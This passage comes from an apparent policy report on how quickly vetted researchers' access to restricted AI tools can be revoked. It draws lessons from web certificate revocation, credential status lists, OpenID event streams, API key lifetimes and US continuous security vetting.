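The second term halves about every nine and a half days, so most owners who were going to act did so within a few weeks. The first term stays at 83%, which, taken literally, means that owners would never revoke 83% of the vulnerable certificates. Three weeks of data can't establish that, but distributing revocations faster would not have helped with certificates whose owners never requested revocation.

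About 95% of CAs had signed a new revocation list within the previous 24 hours, so they could have published most revocations within a day of deciding on them. Revocations also fell every weekend, which suggests that the delay came from people, either at the websites or at the CAs. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* reports that owners revoked and replaced more than 30,000 affected certificates but kept the same private keys, so anyone who had already stolen a key could use it with the new certificate.

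After Heartbleed exposed website keys to possible theft, site owners had a strong reason to revoke their certificates, because a thief could impersonate their sites, but most didn't. Ana has a reason not to request revocation, because she would lose access she wants, so her issuer can't wait for her to ask. But many administrators may have gambled that nobody had taken their keys, and an issuer that learns of a proven theft or a dismissal would probably act faster.

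### What browsers checked

Liu and colleagues traced certificate revocation from the website to the browser, using 74 scans made between October 2013 and March 2015 that yielded about 5 million valid certificates. By the end of that period, owners had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, compared with just over 1% before it. Some servers kept presenting certificates that their owners had revoked.

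The researchers then built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser in its default settings both checked all the revocation information it should and rejected certificates when that information was missing. Only Internet Explorer 11 blocked a site outright when it could not determine whether the site's own certificate had been revoked. None of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation.

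These results are more than ten years old, and browsers have changed since, but the stand-off that Liu and colleagues describe could easily recur with researcher credentials. Website administrators said they didn't need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, while browser developers cited the rarity of revocation as a reason not to check. Similarly, a university has little reason to report promptly that a researcher has left if AI companies ignore its reports, and an AI company won't spend much on handling reports that rarely arrive.

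### Lists compiled by browser makers

Browser makers eventually took over gathering revocations. Google collects CRLs, selects some entries and sends them to Chrome in a compact file called a *CRLSet*. Chrome checks certificates against this file on the user's device, so the thief in the café has no query to block and the CA learns nothing about the visit.

But Google kept the file small. Its limit was 250 KB when Liu and colleagues studied it, and they found that it contained 41,105 of about 11.5 million revocations, or 0.35%. Ten years later the figure was about 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Google meant the file to cover only the most important revocations. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objects that nobody can reliably identify those, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason.

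Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues designed *CRLite* to send browsers every revocation in compressed form. Mozilla's servers list the existing certificates using public logs, where CAs record the certificates they issue, and check the CRLs to see which are revoked. They then build a *filter*, a compact test that flags every revoked certificate but also a few valid ones by mistake. Because the servers have the full list of certificates, they can find these mistakes in advance and add a second table to correct them. The browser then gets an exact answer for every certificate the filter covers.

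Schanck, who works at Mozilla, made the filter smaller by grouping certificates by issuer, because some issuers revoke a larger share of their certificates than others. His version stored the status of more than 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones in 6.7 MB.

Mozilla enabled CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and for Android users in Firefox 145, according to jschanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker. On desktop, Firefox downloads about 300 KB of revocation data a day and updates it every 12 hours. As CRLite replaced OCSP, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds, although browser makers had feared for years that better revocation checking would slow browsing.

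In Schanck's tests, CRLite lacked information on 7% of the certificates that users of Firefox's trial version encountered, and he believes most of these were too new for the filter to cover. A mass revocation would also make the filter file much larger. He calculates that if a CA with 180 million certificates revoked a week's worth of them, or 14 million, its share of the file would grow from about 0.3 MB to 10.6 MB.

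The larger weakness is that this protection depends on which browser a person uses. When Mozilla announced the system in August 2025, it described Firefox as the only browser with comprehensive private checking and hoped other browsers would adopt the system. A bank that revokes its certificate can't choose its customers' browsers. Similarly, a university that withdraws Ana's status would depend on each AI company to build and maintain a check.

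### Revocations caused by an issuer's own mistake

A CA sometimes has to revoke certificates whose owners have done nothing wrong. In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, found a mistake in how it had checked who controlled certain domains. The industry's rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. Some customers could not install replacements in time without disrupting their services, and one of them obtained a temporary court order to stop the revocation. DigiCert then gave some customers a few more days. In 2020 Let's Encrypt had announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates because of a bug in its own checks, but it retreated from a similar deadline and revoked only 1.7 million.

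An issuer of researcher credentials could face the same choice. Suppose it discovers that one of its reviewers approved 500 scientists without confirming where they worked. Most of them are probably genuine. If the issuer cuts them all off that afternoon, it will stop a lot of legitimate research, and some of the scientists may well sue. If it waits, it may leave an impostor with access to restricted biology. Rules that set a deadline for revocation should also specify what happens when the issuer is at fault and how quickly it must recheck the people affected.

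### Replacing revocation with short lifetimes

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Ristić reports that the service had been answering about 12 billion queries a day, a figure Let's Encrypt's executive director gave to the security researcher Scott Helme. Aas gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and the cost of running the service as another. Let's Encrypt still publishes CRLs, which browser makers can collect. Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, postponed its withdrawal from OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop relying on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

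McPherrin presents six-day certificates as an answer to unreliable revocation. A thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to 90 days with a normal Let's Encrypt certificate, but for less than a week with a six-day one. Google Trust Services also issues short-lived certificates, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because many websites haven't fully automated their renewals. It will cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

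The rest of the industry is moving in the same direction. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a schedule of shorter maximum certificate lifetimes. The vote ended in April 2025 after a long debate and several drafts (Davidson, 2025, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*). The dates in the table come from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (PostQuantum, 2025).

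| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The limit in late 2026 is therefore 200 days. The schedule also limits how long a CA may reuse evidence. Under the proposal in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), a CA may eventually reuse its check that the applicant controls a domain for only 10 days, down from 398. If a CA issues a 47-day certificate on the last day it can use that check, the evidence will be 57 days old when the certificate expires. Under the old limits it could have been 796 days old. For other evidence, such as the identity of the organisation behind the site, the reuse limit falls only from 825 days to 398. An organisation's identity seldom changes, unlike control of a domain, which can change hands quickly.

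One CA, TWCA, abstained from the vote because it thought the cut from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA argued that nobody can show users how much risk a 100-day certificate would carry. It also feared that websites might give up encryption if they failed to automate renewal.

TWCA's first point is hard to dismiss. Even Ristić, who supports short lifetimes, says people rarely hear of attacks with stolen keys and certificates. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them. Either way, the forum had little data on harm to guide its choice between 100 days and 47. The second objection has a counterpart in research. If renewals often fail, a laboratory may start sharing the one login that still works, and then the provider can no longer tell who is using it.

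### A one-day credential for a researcher

Suppose an issuer vets Ana and gives her a status that lasts a year. Each morning her software asks the issuer for a new credential. The issuer's system looks up her status and, if it still holds, signs a credential valid for 24 hours. Both AI companies check the signature and the expiry time before they give her access to the restricted version of their tools. They also end her open sessions when the credential expires and tie her API keys to it.

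When the issuer ends Ana's status, both companies refuse her within 24 hours, so the forgotten message that earlier left her with 305 days of access would no longer matter. Designers of European digital identity wallets similarly argue for attestations that last at most 24 hours.

Short-lived credentials shorten only part of the revocation latency. The latency is at most *d* + *ℓ*, where *d* is the time from the event until the issuer ends the status and *ℓ* is the life of a credential. If Ana leaves on 1 March and her university corrects its records on 1 June, *d* is 92 days, and with daily credentials she may keep access for 93. Hourly credentials would save less than a day. They would help much more if the issuer learned of a serious breach within minutes, because the remaining life of the credential would then make up most of the delay.

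A short lifetime also makes an outage more likely to interrupt researchers' access. If the issuer's system goes down, nobody can renew, and researchers lose access as their credentials expire. If each credential lasts *ℓ* hours and the software replaces it every *r* hours, a researcher has at least *ℓ* − *r* hours left when an outage begins, so an outage shorter than that interrupts nobody's work.

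| Life of each credential | Software replaces it every | Longest access after the status ends | Longest harmless outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| 72 hours | 8 hours | 72 hours | 64 hours |
| 160 hours | 24 hours | 160 hours | 136 hours |

If an issuer's system fails at six on a Friday evening and nobody repairs it until nine on Monday, the outage lasts 63 hours. With one-day credentials, every researcher would lose access to restricted tools for much of the weekend, while three-day credentials would just cover the outage. A small professional body without staff on call might reasonably choose three days. An issuer that can repair its system at night could choose one day, and providers could ask for even shorter lifetimes for their most dangerous tools.

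### How far the comparison with websites holds

Revocation should be easier for AI companies than it was for browsers. A browser may be connected to an attacker's network, where the attacker can block its revocation checks. An AI company checks credentials on its own servers, so someone using a stolen credential can't block its messages to the issuer. Ristić thinks OCSP could still work well in private systems where the same party controls both ends. AI companies and issuers are separate bodies, but there are few of them, and a contract could require every AI company to refuse access when it can't confirm that a credential is still valid.

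There would also be far fewer researcher credentials than there are web certificates. Entries in the CRLs that Liu and colleagues measured averaged 38 bytes. If an issuer had 10,000 researchers and revoked the credentials of 100, its list would be under 4 KB, and each provider could download it every few minutes.

Failing closed would also do less damage here than in a browser. A browser either loads the bank's website or doesn't, but an AI company that can't confirm Ana's status can give her the public version of the model until the issuer's system recovers. She would temporarily lose help with restricted virology but could still get help with her statistics. Companies would still be tempted to fail open, because paying customers whose access is interrupted may move to a rival that doesn't interrupt it. That is a good reason to require failing closed in every provider's contract.

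With so few parties, an ordinary revocation list could end access as quickly as a one-day credential. If providers refused everyone whenever their copy of the list was more than 24 hours old, a revoked researcher would lose access within a day of being removed from the issuer's records. But short-lived credentials require less of each provider. Software that accepts credentials has to read the expiry date anyway, whereas checking a list is an extra step that a company can neglect for years without anyone outside noticing. Browser makers neglected it despite far more public scrutiny than a biology access programme is likely to get.

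The comparison is weakest at renewal. A website can prove automatically that it still controls its domain, and under the new schedule a CA will eventually have to repeat this test if its last one is more than ten days old, so each new certificate will rest on recent evidence. Let's Encrypt requires short-lived certificates for IP addresses because it wants to check them more often, as they change hands more often than domain names.

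Ana's daily credential contains no such evidence, because a machine can't directly test whether she still has a job or whether her project is still running. An issuer could renew a false status every day and make it look freshly confirmed, unless she has to log in through a university that promptly closes the accounts of people who leave.

Automatic renewal can also help a thief. If he takes over the account that requests Ana's credentials, rather than copying a single credential, he gets a new one every morning. Similarly, after Heartbleed, a thief with a website's old private key could have used it with the replacement certificate if the site kept the same key. The issuer can make it harder for a thief to renew Ana's credentials by requiring a physical security key. Once the issuer discovers the theft, it can stop the next credential, but the current one may still work for up to 24 hours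 unless the issuer can reach every provider at once.

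## The case for telling every provider at once

If an issuer can notify every provider at once, a thief can't go on using Ana's credential for the rest of the day. The issuer can't act on a theft, a dismissal or a false application until it hears of it. Once it has, waiting for the credential to expire or leaving each provider to discover the problem alone prolongs a danger that the issuer could end with a short message.

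Current contracts don't provide for such a message. OpenAI's biology terms require a university to report misuse, but not to the protein-design company. To warn that company too, someone at the university would have to know which other tools Ana uses and whom to contact.

Sharing also shortens the time to discovery. Suppose Ana has access at five companies and starts to misuse all of it. Each company would take 30 days on average to notice, with the same chance on any day and independently of the others. If they keep their findings to themselves, the last company notices after an average of

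30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 68 days.

If the first company to notice tells the issuer, and the issuer tells the other four, all five can act after an average of 30/5 = 6 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the companies may overlook the same kinds of misuse for the same reasons. But someone whom one company has just shut out has a strong motive to try another immediately.

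### Looking up a credential in a status list

In the first of two designs, the issuer publishes a *status list*, a file that any provider can check to see whether a credential is still valid. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes one version, written for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. When the issuer creates Ana's credential, it assigns her a random position in a long row of bits, say number 40,312, and writes that number and the list's web address into the credential. Her bit starts at 0. To revoke the credential, the issuer changes the bit to 1, signs the new list and publishes it. When Ana next presents her credential, the provider fetches the list, checks the signature and looks at bit 40,312.

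The file is small enough to fetch every few minutes, as is an ordinary revocation list for a few thousand researchers, so a provider that checks only once a day does so by choice. The standard requires at least 131,072 entries, which take up 16 KB before compression.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a similar design for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The two designs differ in what an entry can record and in what a provider should do when it can't get the list.

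| | W3C Bitstring Status List | IETF Token Status List |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in late 2026 | W3C Recommendation since May 2025 | Draft 21, in final editing before publication |
| What an entry can record | Revocation (permanent), suspension (reversible), the existence of an updated credential, or a custom message | Valid, invalid, suspended, or one of five codes that each programme can define for itself |
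| How long a provider may reuse its copy | The issuer may set a refresh time and an end date; there is no default refresh time | The issuer should set both a refresh time and an end date |
| If the provider can't get the list | The check ends in an error | The provider should reject the credential |

A provider must stop relying on its copy of the list after the end date, but fetching a new copy at the refresh time is only recommended. In the sample list that Looker and colleagues print, the refresh time is 12 hours and the end date is 7,000 days after the date of issue. They mean the sample only to illustrate the format, but a provider with such a list could use the same copy for nineteen years without breaking a binding rule. They leave the frequency of checks to the provider, though they allow a group of organisations to set its own policy. A biology access programme would need such a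 policy, with an end date perhaps one day after issue.

The delay also depends on when the provider starts counting the refresh time. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every 12 hours and revokes Ana just after one comes out. The next list, 12 hours later, will show the revocation. If a provider fetched the old list a minute before that and waits 12 hours from then, it will learn of the revocation almost 24 hours after it happened. If it counts from the time the issuer signed the list, it will learn in little more than 12 hours. Looker and colleagues recommend the slower method because it spreads the load on the issuer's server, and suggest the faster one for critical uses. Load is hardly a concern when only a handful of AI companies are fetching a small file.

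### Sending an event to each provider

In the second design, the issuer sends each provider a message when something changes. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, announced final versions of three specifications for such messages. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how systems send and receive them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about sessions and credentials, and Risk Information Sharing and Coordination (RISC) defines messages about accounts, such as a notice that one has been hijacked. Before then, according to IT Brief New Zealand, systems that accepted another organisation's logins had no way to receive security updates after a user logged in, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks.

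Under the *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025), the provider starts by asking the issuer's server to open a *stream*, a channel for messages, and lists the kinds of event it wants. It can ask the issuer to push each event to a web address as it happens, or collect events itself. If the provider doesn't choose, the issuer must assume that the provider will collect them, so a provider that wants immediate notice has to ask for it.

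The provider may also have to name the people it wants to hear about. Some issuers start a stream with everyone relevant already on it. Others start with nobody, so the provider will receive nothing about Ana until it adds her.

When the issuer revokes Ana's credential, its software sends a signed event that identifies the issuer, the intended recipient, Ana and the type of change. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) classifies this as a credential change, with the credential type "verifiable-credential" and the change type "revoke". The issuer can also include the time of the revocation, what triggered it (an administrator, the user, a policy or a system), and separate explanations for the provider's staff and for Ana.

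The provider then has to find the right account. If the issuer knows Ana by her university email address and she signed up with a personal one, the provider won't find her account even if the message arrives. The issuer and the provider have to agree on an identifier for each researcher when they first grant access, because they won't have time to work it out during a theft.

A university's identity system could send some of these events automatically. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a commercial product that watches for changes in a person's record and sends a session-revocation event when the record meets set conditions. A university could use something similar to notify providers as soon as its personnel office marks Ana as a leaver, though the notice would be late if the office were late in marking her.

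### When a message goes missing

One failed download of a status list only delays the revocation by one interval, because Ana's bit is still 1 the next time the provider fetches the file. But the issuer normally sends an event once, so if it is lost, the provider may never learn of the change from the stream.

SSF relies on two older internet standards for delivery. Under both, the provider acknowledges each event, and the issuer can resend an event if it receives no acknowledgement. But the issuer may eventually discard an event it can't deliver, and the two parties decide how long it should keep trying.

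The provider also has to know that the stream still works. An issuer that revokes 100 credentials a year sends an event every three or four days on average, so several days without one could mean that no credentials were revoked or that the connection has failed. To find out, the provider can ask the issuer to send a test message through the stream. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that issuers support this.

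The issuer may set a period of inactivity after which it can pause, disable or delete a stream. If the issuer pushes events, receiving them doesn't count as activity by the provider. The provider has to contact the issuer's management system to reset the timer, and could lose the stream if it only waits for messages. The rule requires the issuer to announce that it has paused or disabled a stream, but doesn't cover deletion.

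A draft of stricter common requirements, *OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2024), would make issuers state how many events they keep for a paused stream, or for how long. It was still not final in autumn 2026. The working group decided on 15 September to make changes and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The underlying specifications are also new. The Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that companies first tested their products together against the final texts in October 2025.

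An issuer can cover most of these gaps by using both designs, pushing an event for speed and changing the bit in the list as a backup. If the network loses one event in a hundred and providers fetch the list daily, 99 of every 100 revocations take effect within seconds and the other within a day. A short-lived credential limits how long revoked access can last if a provider also fails to check the list.

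### Everything that depends on one credential

Ana may keep what she has already obtained with her credential even after it ends. Anthropic's programme for vetted cybersecurity customers shows how much a vetted user can obtain. That programme leaves the company's biology safeguards in place, but a biology programme on the same platform would probably have the same parts.

First, if the provider checked Ana's credential only when she logged in, she can keep using her open browser session until it ends. CAEP has a session-revoked event for this. The event can cover every session that matches a description, so one message naming Ana can close her sessions on her laptop and her phone.

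Closing a session doesn't affect her API keys. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help-centre page from October, keys in the programme's lowest tier, Defense Access, would expire every seven days during a transition period. By early December Anthropic had specified that until 15 December 2026 the tier allows only keys that expire within seven days, and that after that date it allows none. In the company's developer console, customers in the two higher tiers must already turn keys off. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a short-lived credential.

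A seven-day key limits the damage only if Ana can't create another one on the sixth day. The provider must block new keys as soon as it learns of the revocation, and ideally it would cancel her existing keys too. CAEP's standard list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, so an issuer and a provider must agree on their own type if they want to send events about keys.

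Revoking one person's access is harder when accounts are shared. Anthropic approves an organisation, whose administrator can then add people without a new application. On Anthropic's Team plans, the administrator can't limit access to only some users. To shut out Ana alone, the administrator would have to remove her from the plan. If her laboratory also shares one API key, cancelling it interrupts all her colleagues' work, but leaving it active lets her use any copy she took with her. Giving each person or automated job a separate key avoids this problem.

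Resellers can also delay revocation. Anthropic's customers can use Claude through cloud companies and other firms' platforms, and they can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or Amazon Web Services accounts. In October Anthropic warned that changes to access on Bedrock, an Amazon service, could take some time to reach the linked account. So a provider may close Ana's direct access in a second but still serve her through a reseller, whose delay then determines the revocation latency.

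Ana may also have left an AI agent running, perhaps to work through a list of protein designs overnight. If the provider checked her credential only at the start, the agent can continue long after she loses her status, and it may have started other agents or created its own keys. The provider needs a record of which credential each session, key and agent came from. It can then end everything derived from Ana's credential when the credential ends, and check the credential again at each request for restricted help. SSF events can already refer to automated users as well as people. When the provider stops an agent, it can save the unfinished work for the head of the laboratory, since the project may still be legitimate.

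### A latency budget

The delays add up as a revocation passes from the employer to the issuer, then to the provider and finally to the last key. The table shows two cases. The seven days for a key come from Anthropic's transition rule, on the assumption that Ana, or the thief, created the key just before the provider learned of the revocation. The other figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Ana leaves her job | A thief takes over Ana's account |
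|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 14 days | 2 hours |
| The issuer decides | 3 days | 1 hour |
| The issuer publishes the decision | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| The provider next checks the list | 1 day | 1 day |
| The last key lapses | 7 days | 7 days |
| **Total** | **25 days 1 hour** | **8 days 4 hours** |
| Total with an immediate event and immediate cancellation of keys | 17 days | 3 hours |

When Ana leaves her job, checking the list continuously instead of once a day saves one of the 25 days, or 4%. Cancelling her keys saves seven days, or 28%. The remaining 17 days pass before the issuer has anything to publish, so no standard for sending messages can shorten them. An issuer that wants to shorten them should spend its money on getting prompt notice from employers. It could also drop the three-day decision for simple departures, since a confirmed leaving date needs little judgement.

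In the stolen-account case, 98% of the delay comes from publishing the revocation, checking for it and waiting for the key to lapse. Telling every provider immediately and cancelling the key at once would cut the delay from over eight days to three hours. Faster checks alone would save only 12%, because the thief's key would still work for a week. If an issuer buys an expensive event system but providers still let old keys run out, it removes only the smaller part of the delay.

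The days saved also matter more when an account is stolen, since the thief presumably took it to use it. This is the best argument for telling every provider at once, although doing so does little about the far more common case of a researcher who moves.

The case for telling every provider at once depends on somebody noticing the theft quickly. A thief who asks plausible questions at normal hours might go undetected for two months. In that case, the technical stages would account for only about 12% of the delay, and better detection would help more than faster messages.

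### One false notice

Telling every provider at once spreads mistakes as quickly as warnings. If the issuer confuses Ana with another scientist of the same name, she loses access to every restricted tool within seconds. A rival who wants to delay her work has to deceive only one body. Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key could shut out all its researchers at once.

Suppose again that Ana uses five companies, and each wrongly suspects her of misuse in one year out of a hundred, independently of the others. If the companies act separately, the chance that at least one of them closes her account in a given year is 4.9%, and the chance that all five do is negligible. If the issuer forwards every suspicion as an order to close her account, one correct alarm can protect everyone, but the chance that a false alarm closes all five accounts and stops all her work rises to 4.9%.

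The issuer can reduce this danger by investigating each alarm before ordering a revocation. If it rejects nine out of ten false alarms, the yearly chance that Ana wrongly loses all her access falls to about 0.5%. Investigating also gives a real attacker more time, so the issuer can send a provisional warning at once and revoke only in confirmed cases. Under the W3C standard, revocation is permanent, so an issuer that has only a suspicion should mark the credential as suspended.

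### Reason codes

The other objection is that providers accepted the same credential for different purposes. Suppose Ana's grant ends. The protein-design company gave her a full copy of a powerful tool for that one project, so its reason for trusting her is gone. The language-model company relied on her university post, which she still holds. A revocation notice that gave no reason would make both companies shut her out, and the language-model company would be wrong to do so.

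A notice can instead carry a *reason code*, a short standard label for what has changed, and let the provider decide what to do. SSF permits this. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each group of users choose whether events are for information only, call for further checks or require enforcement. The IETF design has room for five programme-defined codes, enough to cover the five main ways a vetted status becomes false.

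| Reason code | What a provider could do at once | What it could then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Account stolen | Close all sessions and cancel all keys | Restore access with a new credential |
| Employment ended | Stop access that relied on that employer | Accept a new employer's endorsement |
| Project ended | Stop access granted for that project | Keep access granted for other reasons |
| Suspected misconduct | Suspend the most dangerous tools | Ask for details, then restore or end access |
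| Error in the original vetting | Suspend access that relied on the disputed fact | Check the evidence again |

A provider can limit a researcher's access without ending it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme, and a biology provider could likewise let Ana keep her less dangerous tools while it looks into a suspicion.

The standards don't yet include a set of reason codes suited to researchers. RISC events can give "hijacking" as the reason for disabling an account, but CAEP's explanations are free text, which software can't reliably act on. An access programme would have to write its own list of codes and tell providers to refuse access when they receive one they don't recognise. It should also send the reason in a private event and keep it off the public list, because Looker and colleagues warn that any entry other than "valid" or "invalid" is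 likely to reveal something about the holder.

Leaving the decision to providers brings back some of the delay. If the language-model company takes ten days to consider a notice of suspected misconduct, Ana keeps her access for ten days, however quickly the notice arrived. The programme can avoid this by requiring providers to apply the first response in the table within an hour and make their own decision afterwards. For a stolen account, the programme should give providers no discretion over the first step. No provider has a good reason to keep serving a thief, and Ana loses little if the notice is wrong, because she can prove who she is and get a new credential the same day.

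## The case for continuous vetting, and what US clearance reform has shown

An issuer can't send a warning until somebody notices a problem. Continuous vetting partly automates this by having computers check a person's records and alert security staff to anything new. The US government has enrolled everyone who holds a national security position and has used the method for several years, but it has published little about what the checks find.

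### Why the government gave up periodic reviews

The old reviews came every five to fifteen years. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) heard that this system dated from the 1940s and 1950s, when people usually stayed in one job for life, and that investigators did almost all the work on paper and in person.

The 2013 Washington Navy Yard shooting showed that clearance holders could get into serious trouble between scheduled reviews. Aaron Alexis, a contractor who had held a Secret clearance since 2008, killed twelve people there. Police had arrested him in 2010 after he fired a gun through the ceiling of his flat, but his next review was still years away. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency files the same year, had no known criminal record, so his case gives less support to automated record checks.

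The reviews also fell behind. In 2015 two security breaches at the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations, exposed files on more than 22 million people, according to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026). The breaches reduced the office's capacity to investigate. By 2018 it had about 725,000 open cases, and a Top Secret clearance took 411 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that runs the reform of federal vetting.

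That reform, *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, began in March 2018. It built on continuous evaluation, a form of automated checking that the Defense Department had piloted since the early 2000s. When GAO examined these pilots for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), intelligence officials no longer intended the automated checks to replace periodic reinvestigations. Defense officials said they couldn't afford both. The reform let agencies stop reinvestigating anyone enrolled in a broad enough set of checks.

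The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021 (Bertuca, 2021, *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*), and the rest of the national security workforce was enrolled by the end of 2022. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's vetting, ended periodic reinvestigations with a few exceptions. Clearance holders still have one fixed deadline, which is to update their vetting questionnaire every five years.

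### From a record to a decision

Applicants for a clearance sign a release that lets the government keep collecting their records while they hold a sensitive position. DCSA then enrols them in its system, Mirador, or their agency uses a similar one run by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

The version of continuous vetting now used for national security staff requires checks in seven categories of data, while a more basic version requires three. Secondary lists of the seven contradict each other, as the job-board article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* warns, so outsiders can't easily tell exactly what the government searches. One source is the FBI's Rap Back service, which keeps the clearance holder's fingerprints and notifies the agency if police later submit matching prints after an arrest.

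Rap Back works like the event streams described earlier, because the agency doesn't have to keep asking for updates. Where no such service exists, the government learns of an event only when it repeats its search. "Continuous" therefore means something different for each source. A creditor may also take months to report an unpaid debt.

An alert indicates only a possible problem. DCSA staff first confirm that the record belongs to the clearance holder and check whether anyone has already reported the issue. If it is new and serious enough, they ask for an explanation or open an investigation. An *adjudicator*, an official trained to weigh such evidence, then decides whether the person should keep the clearance. Adjudicators across the government follow common guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use and foreign ties.

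The holder normally keeps the clearance while this goes on, although the agency can suspend access if the matter looks serious. It can also act quickly. DCSA has publicised a case in which it received an alert the day after a court issued a warrant for attempted murder. Once staff had validated the alert, the authorities arrested the holder and revoked the clearance, according to FEDmanager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program*. Less serious cases can take much longer. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a manager at the contractor ManTech said unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves into new positions.

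Even with automated checks, clearance holders must tell their security officer about arrests, foreign travel, changes in marital status, and financial or civil actions against them. Many don't, and Kerben, an official quoted in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*, said that people had forgotten to report such things and that the automated checks were meant to catch what went unreported.

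### How many people, and how many alerts

By June 2026 agencies had enrolled 78% of the workforce the reform is meant to cover in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June. The share was 54% for "non-sensitive public trust" jobs, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Agencies were originally supposed to enroll everyone in those jobs by September 2025.

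Enrolment in continuous vetting doesn't guarantee that anyone is running the checks. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports that DCSA's director confirmed the agency was not continuously vetting all enrolled public-trust staff. GAO also found that the sources checked varied from one enrolled person to another.

The number of alerts that staff had to review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Czyz. Many of these alerts repeat information the government already has. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last three months of 2025 gives an average of 1.13 "new actionable alerts" a quarter per hundred people enrolled. If about four million people were enrolled, that would be about 45,000 new alerts a quarter, less than half the number staff reviewed in the spring.

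Older figures on contractors also suggest that the checks find many problems that people had not reported. Partway through fiscal year 2021, DCSA had received 19,000 alerts on 14,000 cleared contractors, about 6% of the total, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process*. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money. The blog adds that 8,000 had failed to report the problem first, as the rules required, and gives this as 48%. But 8,000 is 42% of the alerts and 57% of the people, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different group.

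The Council's quarterly reports for fiscal 2026 leave out two more important numbers, the share of alerts that staff confirmed and the share that ended in revocation. "Actionable" seems to mean that the information was new and worth following up. A clearance holder with an overdue loan can generate an actionable alert, keep the clearance and never pose a danger.

### How much earlier problems surface

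The government's main claim for continuous vetting is that it identifies problematic behaviour sooner. DCSA estimates the average gain at three years for high-risk positions and seven years for moderate-risk ones. The Performance Accountability Council calls similar figures from the Defense Department "staggering".

Neither of the Council's reports explains how officials arrived at these figures, and much of the gain comes from the long intervals between reviews under the old system. If a problem can start at any time in a five-year cycle, the next review is two and a half years away on average. In a ten-year cycle, it is five years away. Backlogs and slow investigations could easily account for the rest of the gain. The estimates may therefore mainly reflect how long people used to go without review.

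They also cover only problems that leave a record. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online until his arrest in April 2023. By then the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting. Colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified material months earlier but didn't report everything they knew, and courts and credit agencies had no record of the problem. To measure detection properly, officials would have to count how many people like him had triggered a useful alert before someone else caught them.

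### The measures GAO asked for

GAO recommended in 2017 that ODNI develop clear, quantifiable performance measures for continuous evaluation. In December 2021 GAO found that ODNI was putting this off until the programme was fully in place. In November 2023 ODNI issued three measures: the number and percentage of eligible people enrolled, the number of new alerts, and the average time to resolve validated alerts. GAO then closed its recommendation.

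The three measures now exist, but an agency could do well on all of them without detecting any of the spies it employs. They don't cover false alerts, revocations, or serious misconduct that the checks failed to find. The Council's reports for April to June 2026 include enrolment and alerts, but not the time taken to resolve them. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows how many alerts were already known, but only in a bar chart without figures. In September 2026 contractors were still asking DCSA for more data.

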